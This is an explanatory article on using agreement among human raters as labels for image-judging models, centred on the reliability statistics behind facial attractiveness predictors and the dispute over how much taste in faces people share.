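# Agreement among human raters as a training signal for models that judge images

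## What raters supply and how their agreement is measured

To train a model that judges images, developers collect photographs, ask people how attractive each face is, what emotion it shows or which of two pictures is better, and train the model to reproduce their answers. For some questions, such as a person's age, developers can check the answers against an outside record like a passport. No such record exists for beauty or for how safe a street feels, so developers rely on agreement instead. If people's answers are similar enough, developers treat the average or majority answer as correct and use it both to train the model and to grade the finished version.

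This has been the usual practice from the attractiveness predictors of 2006 to the preference models that tune image generators in 2026. A *rater* is whoever judges the images, usually a person but in some recent systems another AI model. A *label* is the value a model learns to reproduce for an image, and developers compute it from the judgments of one or more raters. Fairly simple statistics, some of it more than a century old, can explain many of the problems that arise in turning judgments into labels.

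### From judgments to labels

Raters supply a score, a category or a choice. A score is a position on a scale, say from 1 for "very unattractive" to 7 for "very attractive", and the label is usually the mean over raters. Because some people use only the upper end of a scale and others use all of it, researchers often rescale each rater's scores to the same mean and spread before averaging. A category is one answer from a fixed list, such as "happy", "angry" or "afraid". The usual label is the answer with the most votes, called a *hard label*. A *soft label* records the share of raters who gave each answer, so seven votes for fear and three for surprise become 0.7 and 0.3. A choice comes from a *pairwise comparison*, in which a rater sees two images and picks the one that has more of some quality. Developers can turn many such choices into a score per image with the Bradley–Terry model, which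 relates the difference between two images' scores to the probability that a rater picks one over the other.

Averaging and majority voting both discard the spread of answers. If every rater gives one portrait a 4, and half give another a 1 while the rest give it a 7, both portraits average 4, and a model trained on the averages cannot learn that raters disagreed about the second. Discarding the spread does no harm if each image has one right value, differences between raters are independent errors, and the raters represent the people whose opinions matter.

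The assumption that each image has one right value is easy to accept for a question like the sitter's age. Wei and Stillwell (2016), in *How smart does your profile image look?*, had strangers judge the intelligence of Facebook users from their profile pictures, and stated the assumption in its standard form, that an observed rating is a true score plus an error. The assumption fails when raters are asked how much a stranger looks like their own mother or father. Kramer, Mileva and Ritchie (2018), in *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, put this question to students as a test case because raters have no reason to agree on it. The students' answers can be averaged, but the average is not an estimate of a true score.

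Averaging ratings cancels errors only if the errors are independent. If one rater scores a face too high through inattention and another scores it too low, the mean comes out about right. But a rater who dislikes beards will mark a bearded face down consistently, because the low score reflects an opinion rather than a slip. Raters may also share a bias. In Wei and Stillwell's data, people who smiled or wore glasses looked more intelligent to strangers, though neither feature was associated with a higher score on an intelligence test. Adding more raters with the same stereotype does not reduce that error in the average.

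Which people the raters should represent depends partly on the product. Parkinson, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing*, built a system that steers walkers towards streets that look safe, and collected ratings of street photographs from Huddersfield in 70 sessions. Participants who identified as women or girls gave consistently lower safety ratings. The comparison was exploratory and the groups were small, but if the difference holds, a label averaged over all raters overstates how safe these streets feel to women, whose fear of violence is one of the paper's main reasons for building such a system.

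### Agreement with others, with oneself and with the facts

"High agreement" can refer to quite different quantities, and Kramer and colleagues measured several of them in one experiment. Sixty students rated 200 photographs of faces on a seven-point scale, with ten students rating each of six traits. After a short break, they rated all 200 again, which they had not known they would have to do.

*Interrater agreement* is how closely two raters' judgments of the same images match. Here it is the average correlation over all pairs of raters, where 1 means that two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated. It was 0.79 for how masculine or feminine an unfamiliar face looked and 0.37 for how dominant the person looked. *Retest reliability* is how closely a rater's judgments match that same rater's judgments on another occasion. It was 0.87 for gender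 and 0.62 for dominance. Retest reliability limits interrater agreement, because raters whose own answers vary between occasions are unlikely to match other raters closely.

On gender, then, the students agreed with one another almost as well as with themselves. On dominance they fell well short of that, so a good part of what divided them was opinion that each of them held steadily. Psychologists call this part private taste, and the part that raters have in common shared taste. Averaging dominance ratings treats the private taste as if it were error. (Both rounds took place in one sitting, so memory may have pushed the retest figures up a little.)

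The *reliability of the average* is the expected correlation between the average ratings of two equally large groups of raters. It can be much higher than the correlation between one rater's own repeated ratings. When students rated the attractiveness of unfamiliar faces, the reliability of the average was 0.93 for groups of ten, while a single student's first and second ratings correlated at only 0.78.

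*Validity* is whether a judgment is true of the thing judged, and no amount of agreement guarantees it. In Wei and Stillwell's study, 1,122 Facebook users had taken an intelligence test, and at least 24 strangers rated the intelligence of the person in each picture. The combined rating had a reliability of 0.86, which a common rule of thumb counts as excellent, but its correlation with the test scores was only 0.24. Another 24 strangers would have ranked the pictures in much the same order, which would have predicted the test scores about as poorly. A model trained on these labels learns to predict how intelligent people look to strangers, which is a legitimate use of the labels as long as the prediction isn't presented as a measure of intelligence.

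Published studies report these quantities under several names. The *intraclass correlation*, or ICC, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the images rather than between raters looking at the same image. Its size depends heavily on whether it describes one rater or an average of several. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on models of word meaning, uses ICC(1,1) for how well one rater's scores match another's and ICC(1,n) for how well the average of n raters matches the average of n others. Some versions also penalise constant differences between raters. If one rater scores every face exactly one point higher than another, their scores are perfectly consistent but never equal, so selecting all faces "rated above 5" can produce a different set for each rater.

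*Cronbach's alpha* comes from questionnaire research, where it measures how consistent the items of a test are with one another. Face researchers treat each rater as an item. Alpha then equals the intraclass correlation for the average rating, which ignores constant differences between raters. It is the most common measure of agreement in studies of faces, but Kramer and colleagues object that readers mistake it for agreement between individuals.

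For categories, researchers could simply count how often two raters give the same answer, but the count misleads when one answer dominates. *Kappa* corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the share of images on which two raters agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each gave their answers at random in the same proportions. Suppose two raters each mark 10% of images as harmful and agree on 90% of all images. They would agree by chance on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 of the images, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or about 0.44.

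### How averaging raises reliability

The link between one rater and an average of many is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. It follows from the assumption of a true score plus independent error. Let the ratings have a total variance of 1, and let r be the correlation between two single raters. Then r is also the share of the variance that belongs to the images, and 1 − r is error. Averaging over k raters leaves the images' share alone and divides the error by k. The reliability of the average, R, is the images' part of what remains:

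R = r / (r + (1 − r)/k) = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

When raters correlate at only 0.30, one person's ratings account for 9% of the variance in another's. The average of ten such raters' scores still has a reliability of R = 3/3.7 = 0.81. Two developers might therefore describe the same data differently, one reporting "reliability 0.81" and the other "raters correlate at 0.30".

With enough raters, almost any question yields a reliable average. Kramer and colleagues point out that 80 raters whose answers correlate at 0.10 reach an alpha of 0.90. When they asked students about resemblance to a parent, the answers for unfamiliar faces correlated at only 0.08 on average, but the alpha for ten students was still 0.48, close to the 0.47 that the formula predicts. With a hundred students, alpha would have been about 0.90, even though each student would have been thinking of different parents.

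The formula can also estimate the correlation between two single raters from the reliability of a group's average. In the study of profile pictures, the reliability of 0.86 from 24 raters implies a correlation of about 0.20. The 0.86 supports the claim that a second crowd of the same size would produce a similar average, but not Wei and Stillwell's stronger conclusion that most raters agreed with one another.

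### The noise ceiling

Labels computed from a limited number of raters contain error that no model can predict. The *noise ceiling* is the best score any model could reach against such labels. For correlations, *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines it as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings.

The label is Y = T + E, where T is the true value and E is the error that remains after averaging. A perfect model outputs T, and its correlation with the label is the covariance of T and Y divided by the product of their standard deviations. Since E is unrelated to T, the covariance equals Var(T), and the correlation is √(Var(T)/Var(Y)). The ratio Var(T)/Var(Y) is the reliability R, so the highest correlation a model can reach with the label is √R, or 0.90 for the ten raters with R = 0.81.

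The ceiling is higher than R because a second group of raters would add noise, whereas a perfect model would not. In the example, a fresh group of ten would correlate with the first group's labels at 0.81, while a single typical rater would correlate at only 0.49 with the average of the other nine. *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, a study of emotional responses to pictures, reports a single-rater figure of this kind, obtained by leaving out one rater at a time. This is a fair benchmark for "as good as one person", but a model can exceed it and still be well below the ceiling.

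Researchers who have the individual ratings often estimate R by splitting the raters at random into two halves and correlating the halves' average ratings. This correlation, ρ, is the reliability of an average over only half the raters, so they use the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate R for the full group, then take the square root to get the ceiling. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) combines these steps as √(2ρ/(1 + ρ)). The split-half method and the intraclass correlation should give the same ceiling, and in *SCRIBE* the two ceilings differed by no more than 0.005.

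Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, followed these steps for 25 people's ratings of how authentic AI-generated images looked. Parkinson and colleagues did the same for their street photographs.

| Ratings | Correlation between half-groups | Reliability of the full average | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example: ten raters, r = 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
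| Authenticity of generated images (Re Depaolini and Hasson) | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Perceived safety of streets (Parkinson and colleagues) | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

(The street paper reports a ceiling of 0.737, but the square root of its reliability, 0.525, is 0.72.) How good a model looks depends on which column it is compared with. The best network that Re Depaolini and Hasson trained on authenticity correlated with the average rating at 0.63. That is above the half-group figure of 0.50, which would suggest that it outdid people, but it is about three quarters of the ceiling of 0.82.

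The literature sometimes confuses consistency between raters with the highest score a model can reach. An example comes from research on image memorability, which predicts how well people will remember a picture. *Memorability* (2021), a review, lists a "human (upper bound)" of 0.68 for the LaMem collection of photographs and defines it as consistency between observers. *Image Memorability Prediction with Vision Transformers* (2023) later reported a model that reached 0.711. Consistency in this field usually means the correlation between two halves of the participants, as it does in *Understanding and Predicting the Memorability of Outdoor Natural Scenes* (2018). If the 0.68 is such a figure, it understates the ceiling for a model, which is close to 0.90.

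Other papers report R itself as the ceiling, instead of its square root. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), on how people and language models understand abstract words, gives a ceiling of 0.909 where the square root would be 0.95. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) cites the square-root rule but then gives the intraclass correlation as the upper bound. The error makes little difference when reliability is this high, but with a reliability of 0.53 it would lower the ceiling from 0.72 to 0.53 and make a mediocre model appear close to the ceiling.

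*Testing, explaining, and exploring models of facial expressions of emotions* calculates a ceiling for categories too, based on the inconsistency of raters' answers. If people split seven to three over a face, a model that gives one answer for that face can match at most 70% of them. Any such ceiling holds only for the population that supplied the ratings. Parkinson and colleagues say that theirs limits agreement with their participants, not with "some idealised universal perceiver".

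### Weighting the votes: the Dawid–Skene method

A majority vote counts every rater equally, although some are careful and others guess. A developer could weight the votes by each rater's accuracy, but measuring that accuracy directly requires the right answers, which the votes are meant to supply. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, found a way to estimate the accuracies and the answers together. In their example, anaesthetists had graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale, and nobody knew the true grades (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023, *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*). The same procedure can be used when raters judge images instead of patients.

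1. Guess the true class of every image, usually by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate each rater's error rates: how often this person answers "surprise" when the class is fear, and so on for every pair of classes.
3. Return to the images. For each possible class, multiply together the probabilities, under step 2, of the answers that the raters gave, and multiply the result by how common the class is. Rescale so that the probabilities of all classes add up to 1.
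4. Take these probabilities as the new guess, and repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

In step 3, one accurate rater can outweigh two less accurate ones. Suppose classes A and B are equally common, and three raters have estimated accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, whichever class is true. The first rater answers A and the other two answer B. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the truth is A, and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if the truth is B. The probability of class A is therefore 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8, although a majority vote would have chosen B. It would take six raters of accuracy 0.6, all answering B, to outweigh the first rater.

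The 0.8 is the Dawid–Skene estimate of the probability that A is the single correct answer. A soft label would instead give A one third, the share of raters who chose it. As evidence accumulates, the Dawid–Skene estimate moves towards 0 or 1 even if raters remain divided.

How much the Dawid–Skene method improves on majority voting depends on the crowd. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analysed a crowd of a few perfect experts among people who answer at random. When the experts number fewer than about the square root of the crowd, majority voting gets no better than a coin toss as the crowd grows, while the error of the Dawid–Skene estimate falls exponentially. They also present a case, devised by Nihar Shah of UC Berkeley, in which majority voting does better. Most images are of one type and a few are of another.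 Half the raters are 80% correct on the common type but guess on the rare one, and the other half have the opposite strengths. The Dawid–Skene method measures accuracy mainly on the common images, so it gives the first half more weight on every image, including the rare ones, where they are guessing.

The method also cannot detect a mistake that most raters share, because swapping every true class for its opposite and every accuracy for its complement leaves the probability of the observed votes unchanged. Gao and Zhou choose between these two solutions by assuming that raters are, on average, right more often than not. That assumption is false where a stereotype misleads most raters, and the method then rates the few who answer correctly as inaccurate. The calculation also multiplies the raters' probabilities together, which is correct only if their errors are independent given the true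 class.

The method's main assumption is that each image has one true class. Pullin and colleagues aim to estimate that class only "to the extent that this is meaningful and well-defined". A patient's illness often meets this condition, but a face that some people read as frightened and others as surprised may not, and the method cannot report that an image has no single true class. If a rater consistently sees surprise where most see fear, the method treats the difference as that rater's error and then counts their "surprise" labels as partial evidence of fear.

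## Facial attractiveness: the Tel Aviv predictors and the dispute over shared taste

Computer scientists at Tel Aviv University and the Academic College of Tel Aviv-Yaffo published two attractiveness predictors in 2006. They wanted to show that a machine can learn beauty, and they used rater agreement as evidence that there was something to learn. In the same year Johannes Hönekopp, a psychologist at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany, argued that the usual agreement figures cannot show whether people share a taste in faces. He then measured how much of their taste people share and found that it was about half.

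### From agreement to a "universal concept"

Eisenthal, Dror and Ruppin (2006), in *Facial Attractiveness*, used two sets of 92 photographs of young white women, chosen to include both ends of the attractiveness range. Twenty-eight people rated one set from 1 to 7, and 18 people rated the other. The label for each face was its average rating.

Before training a predictor, the researchers used the split-half method to check that the average ratings were stable. Repeated random splits gave correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 for the first set and 0.88 to 0.92 for the second. Ratings from Austria and Israel correlated at 0.82. Raters agreed both within a group and across two countries, so beauty seems to be more than personal opinion. The predictor was the last step in the argument, because if a machine could score faces it had never seen, the shared standard had to depend on something measurable in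 the face.

The researchers described each face in two ways, by the distances and proportions between facial features and by the pixels of the whole photograph, compressed into a smaller set of numbers. They then tried standard learning methods of the time, including support vector machines and nearest neighbours, which scores a new face from the scores of the most similar faces in the training set. The facial measurements were more useful than the pixels. The best predictor's scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the average human ratings, and the researchers concluded that facial beauty is a "universal concept" that a machine can learn.

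As a control, the researchers put random ratings through the same procedure. The correlations averaged 0.28 and reached 0.47 at most. The predictor's correlation of 0.65 was higher than any of these, so it had clearly learned something about the faces. But random ratings contain nothing to learn, so a strict test on unseen faces should give an average near zero. An average of 0.28 suggests that the procedure inflated the scores, as happens when researchers try many settings on a small dataset and keep the best. The predictor's true correlation was probably somewhat below 0.65.

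The larger problem is that the argument infers a universal concept from agreement, although all its figures describe averages. With 14 raters in each half, the averages of the two halves can correlate at 0.92 even if two single raters correlate at only 0.45. The comparison between Austria and Israel also relies on averages, and two countries are weak evidence that anything is universal. Successful training does not show that people agree either, because a model can learn any label that depends on the image in a regular way, including the average opinion of a large, divided group.

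### What "human level" meant

Kagian, Dror and colleagues (2006) improved on this result and made stronger claims in *A Humanlike Predictor of Facial Attractiveness*. They gave the earlier predictor's correlation as 0.6, noted that human raters still outperformed it, and aimed for human-level accuracy.

The Tel Aviv researchers used 91 portraits of young white American women with neutral expressions. Twenty-eight people looked through the whole set to get a sense of the range, then scored each portrait from 1 to 7, and they could change earlier scores. The researchers' software located 84 points on each face and measured the distance between every pair of points and the slope of the line joining them. That produced 6,972 measurements per face, far too many for 91 examples, and most nearly duplicated others. The researchers compressed them into 90 components and added eight numbers for asymmetry,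 skin smoothness, and hair and skin colour.

The predictor was an ordinary linear regression on the most useful of these 98 features. More elaborate methods did not do substantially better. To test the predictor, the researchers held out one of the 91 faces, used the other 90 to choose the number of features and fit the regression, and then predicted the held-out face's score. They repeated this for every face. The predictions had a correlation of 0.82 with the average human ratings. With the uncompressed measurements, the same procedure never got above 0.26.

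For comparison, the average correlation between one rater and the rest was 0.67, and two random halves of the raters correlated at 0.92. Kagian and colleagues concluded that theirs was the first predictor with "accurate, humanlike performance" at this task.

These figures are enough to reconstruct how far single raters agreed, which the paper does not report. The Spearman–Brown formula, turned around, gives the correlation r between two single raters from the correlation R between two groups of k raters:

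r = R / (k − (k − 1)R) = 0.92 / (14 − 13 × 0.92) = 0.92 / 2.04 ≈ 0.45

So one person's scores accounted for about a fifth of the variance in another's. The same model of ratings, a true score plus independent error, also predicts the correlation between one rater and the average of the other 27. The expected value is √(r × R₂₇), where r is the correlation between two single raters and R₂₇ is the reliability of an average over 27 raters, here about 0.96. This gives √(0.45 × 0.96) ≈ 0.66, close to the 0.67 that Kagian and colleagues observed. The published numbers are consistent with one another, and about 0.45 is a safe estimate of the correlation between single raters.

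Whether the predictor's correlation of 0.82 is "human level" depends on whether it is compared with one rater or with the average of many. It is well above the 0.67 of a single rater. But the average of all 28 raters has a reliability of about 0.96, which puts the noise ceiling at √0.96, or 0.98, well above the predictor's score. Correcting for noise in the labels raises the predictor's correlation with the true average to 0.82/0.98, or 0.84. The average of three raters would do about equally well. A small panel of students could therefore have beaten the predictor, but the result was still a real achievement for a linear regression in 2006.

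Outperforming one person is a fairly easy test for the model, because the regression learned to predict the group's average rating, while the raters reported how attractive they themselves found each face. Unlike a model fitted to averages, each rater also has personal tastes and makes occasional mistakes, both of which count against that rater in the comparison.

Another piece of evidence from Kagian and colleagues has the same problem. They treated each rater's 91 scores as a point in space and found that the machine's point was closer, on average, to the human raters' points than any human's was. They took this as a sign of humanlike judgment. But a model trained to predict the average should end up in the middle even if the raters disagree widely, because the average of any set of points lies nearer to them than they typically lie to one another.

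### Hönekopp's objection

Psychologists commonly claimed that people largely agree about which faces are attractive, and Kagian and colleagues cited research making this claim. Hönekopp (2006) argued in *Once More* that the claim rested on misreading Cronbach's alpha as a measure of agreement between individuals.

Earlier studies had typically found correlations of 0.3 to 0.5 between single raters. This looks like weak agreement, but Hönekopp pointed out that the meaning of such a figure depends on retest reliability. If two raters correlate at 0.40 and retest reliability is also 0.40, they share everything stable in their judgments. If retest reliability is 0.80 instead, half of what is stable is private. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to ask each rater about the same faces again.

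Neither Tel Aviv paper reports repeated ratings. The reconstruction above still worked because the formula depends only on the raters' total deviation from the average, regardless of whether those deviations are mistakes or stable opinions.

Hönekopp therefore had people score every face twice, a week apart, and divided the variance in their ratings into parts:

- *Shared taste* is the variance between faces. It is large if some faces please nearly everyone and others please few.
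- *Private taste* is the variance that comes from particular pairings of rater and face. If most people give a face a 5 and one rater gives it a 7 both times, that rater has a stable liking for it that others don't share.
- The remaining parts are differences in raters' overall generosity, small effects of the session, and error that does not repeat.

He defined the *beholder index* as the fraction of stable taste that is private:

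beholder index = private taste / (private taste + shared taste)

The index ranges from 0, if judgments of beauty are the same for everyone, to 1, if they depend entirely on the individual rater.

The beholder index is about 1 minus the ratio of interrater agreement to retest reliability. If S, P and E are the variances due to shared taste, private taste and error, and session effects are ignored, the correlation between two raters is S/(S + P + E), and the correlation between one rater's two sets of scores is (S + P)/(S + P + E). Dividing the first by the second gives the shared fraction, S/(S + P), and the index is 1 minus that fraction.

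Hönekopp ran three experiments with different mixtures of faces and raters. One used white faces and white raters, mostly from the university in Münster and its surroundings. Another used equal numbers of Asian, Black and white faces, with raters from the same three groups, to let private taste influence the ratings as much as possible. In the largest, 50 men and 50 women rated the faces of law students.

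| Experiment | Faces | Raters | Interrater agreement (two sessions) | Retest reliability | Reliability of the average | Beholder index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White faces, white raters | 77 | 31 | 0.40, 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Ethnically mixed faces and raters | 60 | 31 | 0.31, 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.56 |
| Law students' faces, student raters | 54 | 100 | 0.43, 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.44 |

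The averages were as reliable as anything in the Tel Aviv papers, and yet about half of the stable taste behind them was private.

In all three experiments, almost every face had some raters who ranked it high and others who ranked it low. In the ethnically mixed experiment, for example, at least one rater ranked the face with the highest average score first out of 60, and another ranked it 30th.

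A rater who scores every face low may have a different taste or may just use the scale differently, and the index does not distinguish the two. Hönekopp calculated it both with and without counting overall generosity as part of private taste, and counting it raised the index to between 0.57 and 0.65. In the largest experiment, he also found that people who gave higher scores tended to look at the faces for longer, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.31, which suggests that some of them liked the faces more. The correlations are small, and one of the four just missed statistical significance. Still, they are a reason to be cautious about the common practice of rescaling every rater's scores to the same mean, since that removes real differences in liking along with differences in how people use the scale.

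Hönekopp also warned that a preference visible in average ratings need not hold for most of the raters. This warning applies to the simulated experiments that Kagian and colleagues ran with their predictor. They blended the measurements of up to 50 women into composite faces and found that the predicted score rose with the number of faces in the blend, from 3.46 for two to 3.94 for fifty, while the component faces averaged about 3.33. Psychologists had found a similar preference for composites in people, so the predictor had reproduced a pattern that no one had trained it on directly. But it was trained on average ratings, so its higher scores for composites reflect the group's preference, and some raters may well not have shared it.

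### Training sets that span the extremes

The beholder index also depends on which faces people rate. Hönekopp gives the example of two film stars considered very handsome. Their average scores will hardly differ, but many people will firmly prefer one of them, so nearly all the stable variance will come from private taste. A set that mixes film stars with people who have facial deformities would give the opposite result.

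He tested the effect by dividing the faces in each experiment by average score. The middle half formed a set of similar faces, and the top and bottom quarters formed a set of extremes. The index rose to 0.84 for the similar faces and fell to 0.35 for the extremes, because the variance from shared taste was nearly ten times as large among the extremes while the variance from private taste stayed almost constant.

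The last two columns of the table below show the agreement a researcher would have found by checking it in the usual way. The values come from applying the formulas for rater agreement to Hönekopp's variances, with his average error variance of 0.43 held constant.

| Faces rated | Shared taste (variance) | Private taste (variance) | Beholder index | Expected correlation, two raters | Expected correlation, two groups of 14 |
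|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| All faces | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.90 |
| Top and bottom quarters | 1.26 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.94 |

The same people with the same opinions would look divided in the first row and nearly unanimous in the last. Eisenthal, Dror and Ruppin chose photographs that included both extremes of attractiveness and found split-group correlations of 0.90 to 0.95 with groups of 14. Their choice of faces could account for much of that agreement.

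Kagian's data suggest the same thing. The average scores of the 91 women had a standard deviation of 0.94, which corresponds to a shared variance of about 0.85 after the remaining noise is removed, more than in Hönekopp's full sets. Given a correlation of 0.45 between raters, private taste and error together added a variance of about 1.0 to a single rating, compared with 1.1 in Hönekopp's data. The Tel Aviv raters seem to have disagreed about as much as the German ones did, but the faces they rated differed more.

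Including extremes in a training set is reasonable because a regression learns more from faces that differ than from faces that are alike. But it is a mistake to expect the same agreement among raters when the model is used on similar faces, such as to choose between ten flattering portraits of one person. People's tastes have little in common there, and the average label may reflect which raters happened to take part.

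The predictor's accuracy shrinks in the same way. Kagian and colleagues report a normalised squared error of 0.39, which at a standard deviation of 0.94 means a typical error of about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale. That is small compared with the range of average ratings, from 1.42 to 5.75, but when two women's averages differ by half a point, the predicted order is not very reliable.

### What half shared taste is good for

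Hönekopp acknowledged that an index near 0.5 can support either side of the argument over whether taste in faces is shared. He thought it true but misleading to say that standards of beauty are widely shared, because it is equally true that much of taste is private. He also answered the objection that the index can take any value, depending on the photographs. His photographs showed ordinary people whom he and his assistants had approached at universities and adult education centres, and their ages varied about as much as those of people who might consider marrying each other. He argued that a value near 0.5 is therefore reasonable for the faces people meet in daily life.

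That much shared taste justifies some uses of an average label. If a photographer wants to know which portrait will please the most visitors to a website, the average is the right target, and its high reliability helps. The average is also the best guess of how a stranger with unknown taste would rate a face.

The average rating is a poorer guide to any particular person's taste. With an interrater correlation of 0.40, a model that had learned the shared taste perfectly would correlate with one person's ratings at √0.40, or 0.63. A model that had also learned that person's private taste could reach the square root of the retest reliability, √0.74, or 0.86. Improving the averages cannot close that gap. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) found that, for one set of faces, a model of the individual predicted that person's responses better than the majority vote of other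 people did.

### Twins, and a comparison with abstract art

In *Individual aesthetic preferences for faces are shaped mostly by environments, not genes*, Germine, Russell and colleagues (2015) studied twins to look for possible causes of private taste. They first tested how far people agree, using more than 35,000 volunteers on a research website, according to Wellesley College's *New Study Shows Opinions About Beauty Are Shaped By Past Experiences* (2015). After a correction for people's inconsistency with themselves, two people picked at random agreed on 48% and disagreed on 52%, as Medical News Today reported. That is very close to Hönekopp's estimate of half, from a sample hundreds of times as large.

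The twin study compared identical twins, who have nearly all their genes in common, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. If genes shape a preference, identical twins should resemble each other more. If growing up in the same family shapes it, both kinds of twins should have similar preferences. Germine and colleagues found that genes accounted for 22% of the differences in individual face preferences among their 796 pairs of twins, and that most of the remainder came from experiences that twins from the same home don't share.

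Very noisy ratings would produce the same pattern, because random error also makes twins differ, and the standard analysis counts it as individual experience. Germine and colleagues therefore first showed that individual preferences can be measured reliably. Bignardi, Smit and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *Genetic effects on variability in visual aesthetic evaluations are partially shared*, using images that the twins had rated twice and excluding anyone whose two sets of ratings correlated below 0.5. Stable differences between individuals, including differences in how generously they rated overall, still made up 44% of the total variance in ratings of faces, 35% for photographs of scenes and 69% for abstract images.

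Bignardi and colleagues also measured how typical each twin's taste was by correlating their ratings with the average of everyone else's. Genetic differences explained between 26% and 41% of the variation in how typical people's taste was for faces and scenes, and in how generously they scored each type of image. Being close to the average is thus a fairly stable trait of a rater, and a weighting scheme like Dawid–Skene would favour people with ordinary tastes.

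In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016) applied Hönekopp's method to faces and to abstract art, on which few people expect agreement. Ninety-five women in Vienna rated 100 men's faces and 100 abstract paintings twice, a week apart. Half of the women gave their own opinion, and half tried to judge as other people would.

For women who gave their own opinion, the beholder index was 0.74 for paintings and 0.36 for faces. The figure for faces is lower than Hönekopp's overall results but close to the 0.37 he found for women rating men. Leder and colleagues had also used a preliminary study to choose faces that varied widely in attractiveness, which tends to lower the index. They did not test the difference between paintings and faces for significance because they considered the available methods inadequate. The difference is large, though,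 and the plain correlations are consistent with it. Two women's ratings correlated at 0.48 to 0.58 for faces and at about 0.20 for paintings.

Although three quarters of the raters' stable taste in paintings was individual rather than shared, the average ratings had a reliability of 0.92, as high as that of many published labels for faces. If split-group correlations implied a universal concept of beauty, they would also imply a universal concept of good abstract art.

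The women who guessed at other people's opinions are a fairer comparison for a machine that predicts averages. Based on the published variances, one woman's ratings of faces would correlate with the average of a large group at about 0.71 if she gave her own opinion, and at 0.75 if everyone tried to judge as others would. People can set aside some of their private taste when asked, so a test of "human-level" prediction should ask them to. The gain is modest, and the index for faces fell only to 0.27, so the women also had stable disagreements about what other people find attractive.

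Across the 100 faces, the women's average opinions correlated at 0.98 with their average guesses about others' opinions, although the guesses were about 0.8 points higher. For the paintings, the correlation was 0.64. A developer who asks "how attractive is this face?" without saying to whom will therefore get much the same ranking whether raters give their own opinions or guess other people's, but the rankings may differ for art.

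### Larger datasets and other raters

Datasets grew after 2006, and neural networks replaced hand-measured distances. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2015) collected ratings of 500 Asian women's faces for *SCUT-FBP*. Their best network's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.82, the same figure that Kagian and colleagues had reached with 91 faces. The successor dataset, *SCUT-FBP5500*, became a standard benchmark. For it, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2018) assembled 4,000 Asian and 1,500 white faces, with equal numbers of men and women, and had 60 volunteers in China score them from 1 to 5.

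The best of their networks reached a correlation of 0.90 on faces it had not seen. Simple regressions on 18 facial proportions, which are more like the Tel Aviv predictors, reached only 0.59 to 0.67 on the same collection. So part of Kagian's success may have come from using women of similar age, skin colour and expression, among whom a few measurements predict ratings better.

Liang and colleagues call the average of the 60 scores the "ground-truth" and take their agreement figures as a sign that it is sound. Fewer than one score in 200 differed from the average by more than two points, but this is not a demanding test, because two points is half the range of the 1-to-5 scale. They also showed raters about 10% of the faces twice, and any rater whose two sets of scores correlated at less than 0.7 had to score the faces again. They used these repeated ratings, which Hönekopp's method requires,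 for quality control.

The correlation among raters was 0.77 over all faces. The paper doesn't make clear whether this compares raters with one another or with the group average, but either way the noise ceiling for an average of 60 people is above 0.99. Networks at 0.90 therefore had not learned all of the shared taste. All 60 raters were between 18 and 27 years old, which makes the high correlation among them less surprising.

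Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, tested how well such a predictor works for other people. They trained one standard image-recognition network on SCUT-FBP5500, where it reached a correlation of 0.92 on held-out faces, and another on MEBeauty, a multi-ethnic collection of photographs, where it reached 0.75. Then 550 adults in the United States rated 1,374 new images, about half photographs and the rest made by image generators.

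| Predictor's training data | Correlation on held-out faces from the same dataset | Correlation with the US raters |
|---|---|---|
| SCUT-FBP5500 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| MEBeauty | 0.75 | 0.61 |

The predictor with the much better benchmark score did worse with the new raters, and fell just short of the 0.50 minimum that Alvero and colleagues had set in advance for validating it. Noise in the new labels explains little of this, because each image had about 20 ratings. Even if two raters correlated at only 0.30, a predictor could still reach a correlation of about 0.95 with the average rating.

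A difference between Chinese and American taste may not explain the whole drop, because the images differed as well as the raters. More than half of the images came from generators that did not exist when the training photographs were taken, and the study showed every face in an oval crop without hair or background. Alvero and colleagues suggest that predictors trained on real photographs may miss what makes newer synthetic faces appealing, though they did not test this. The result shows that a correlation of 0.92 on a benchmark describes one group of raters and one collection of faces, and may not hold when both change.

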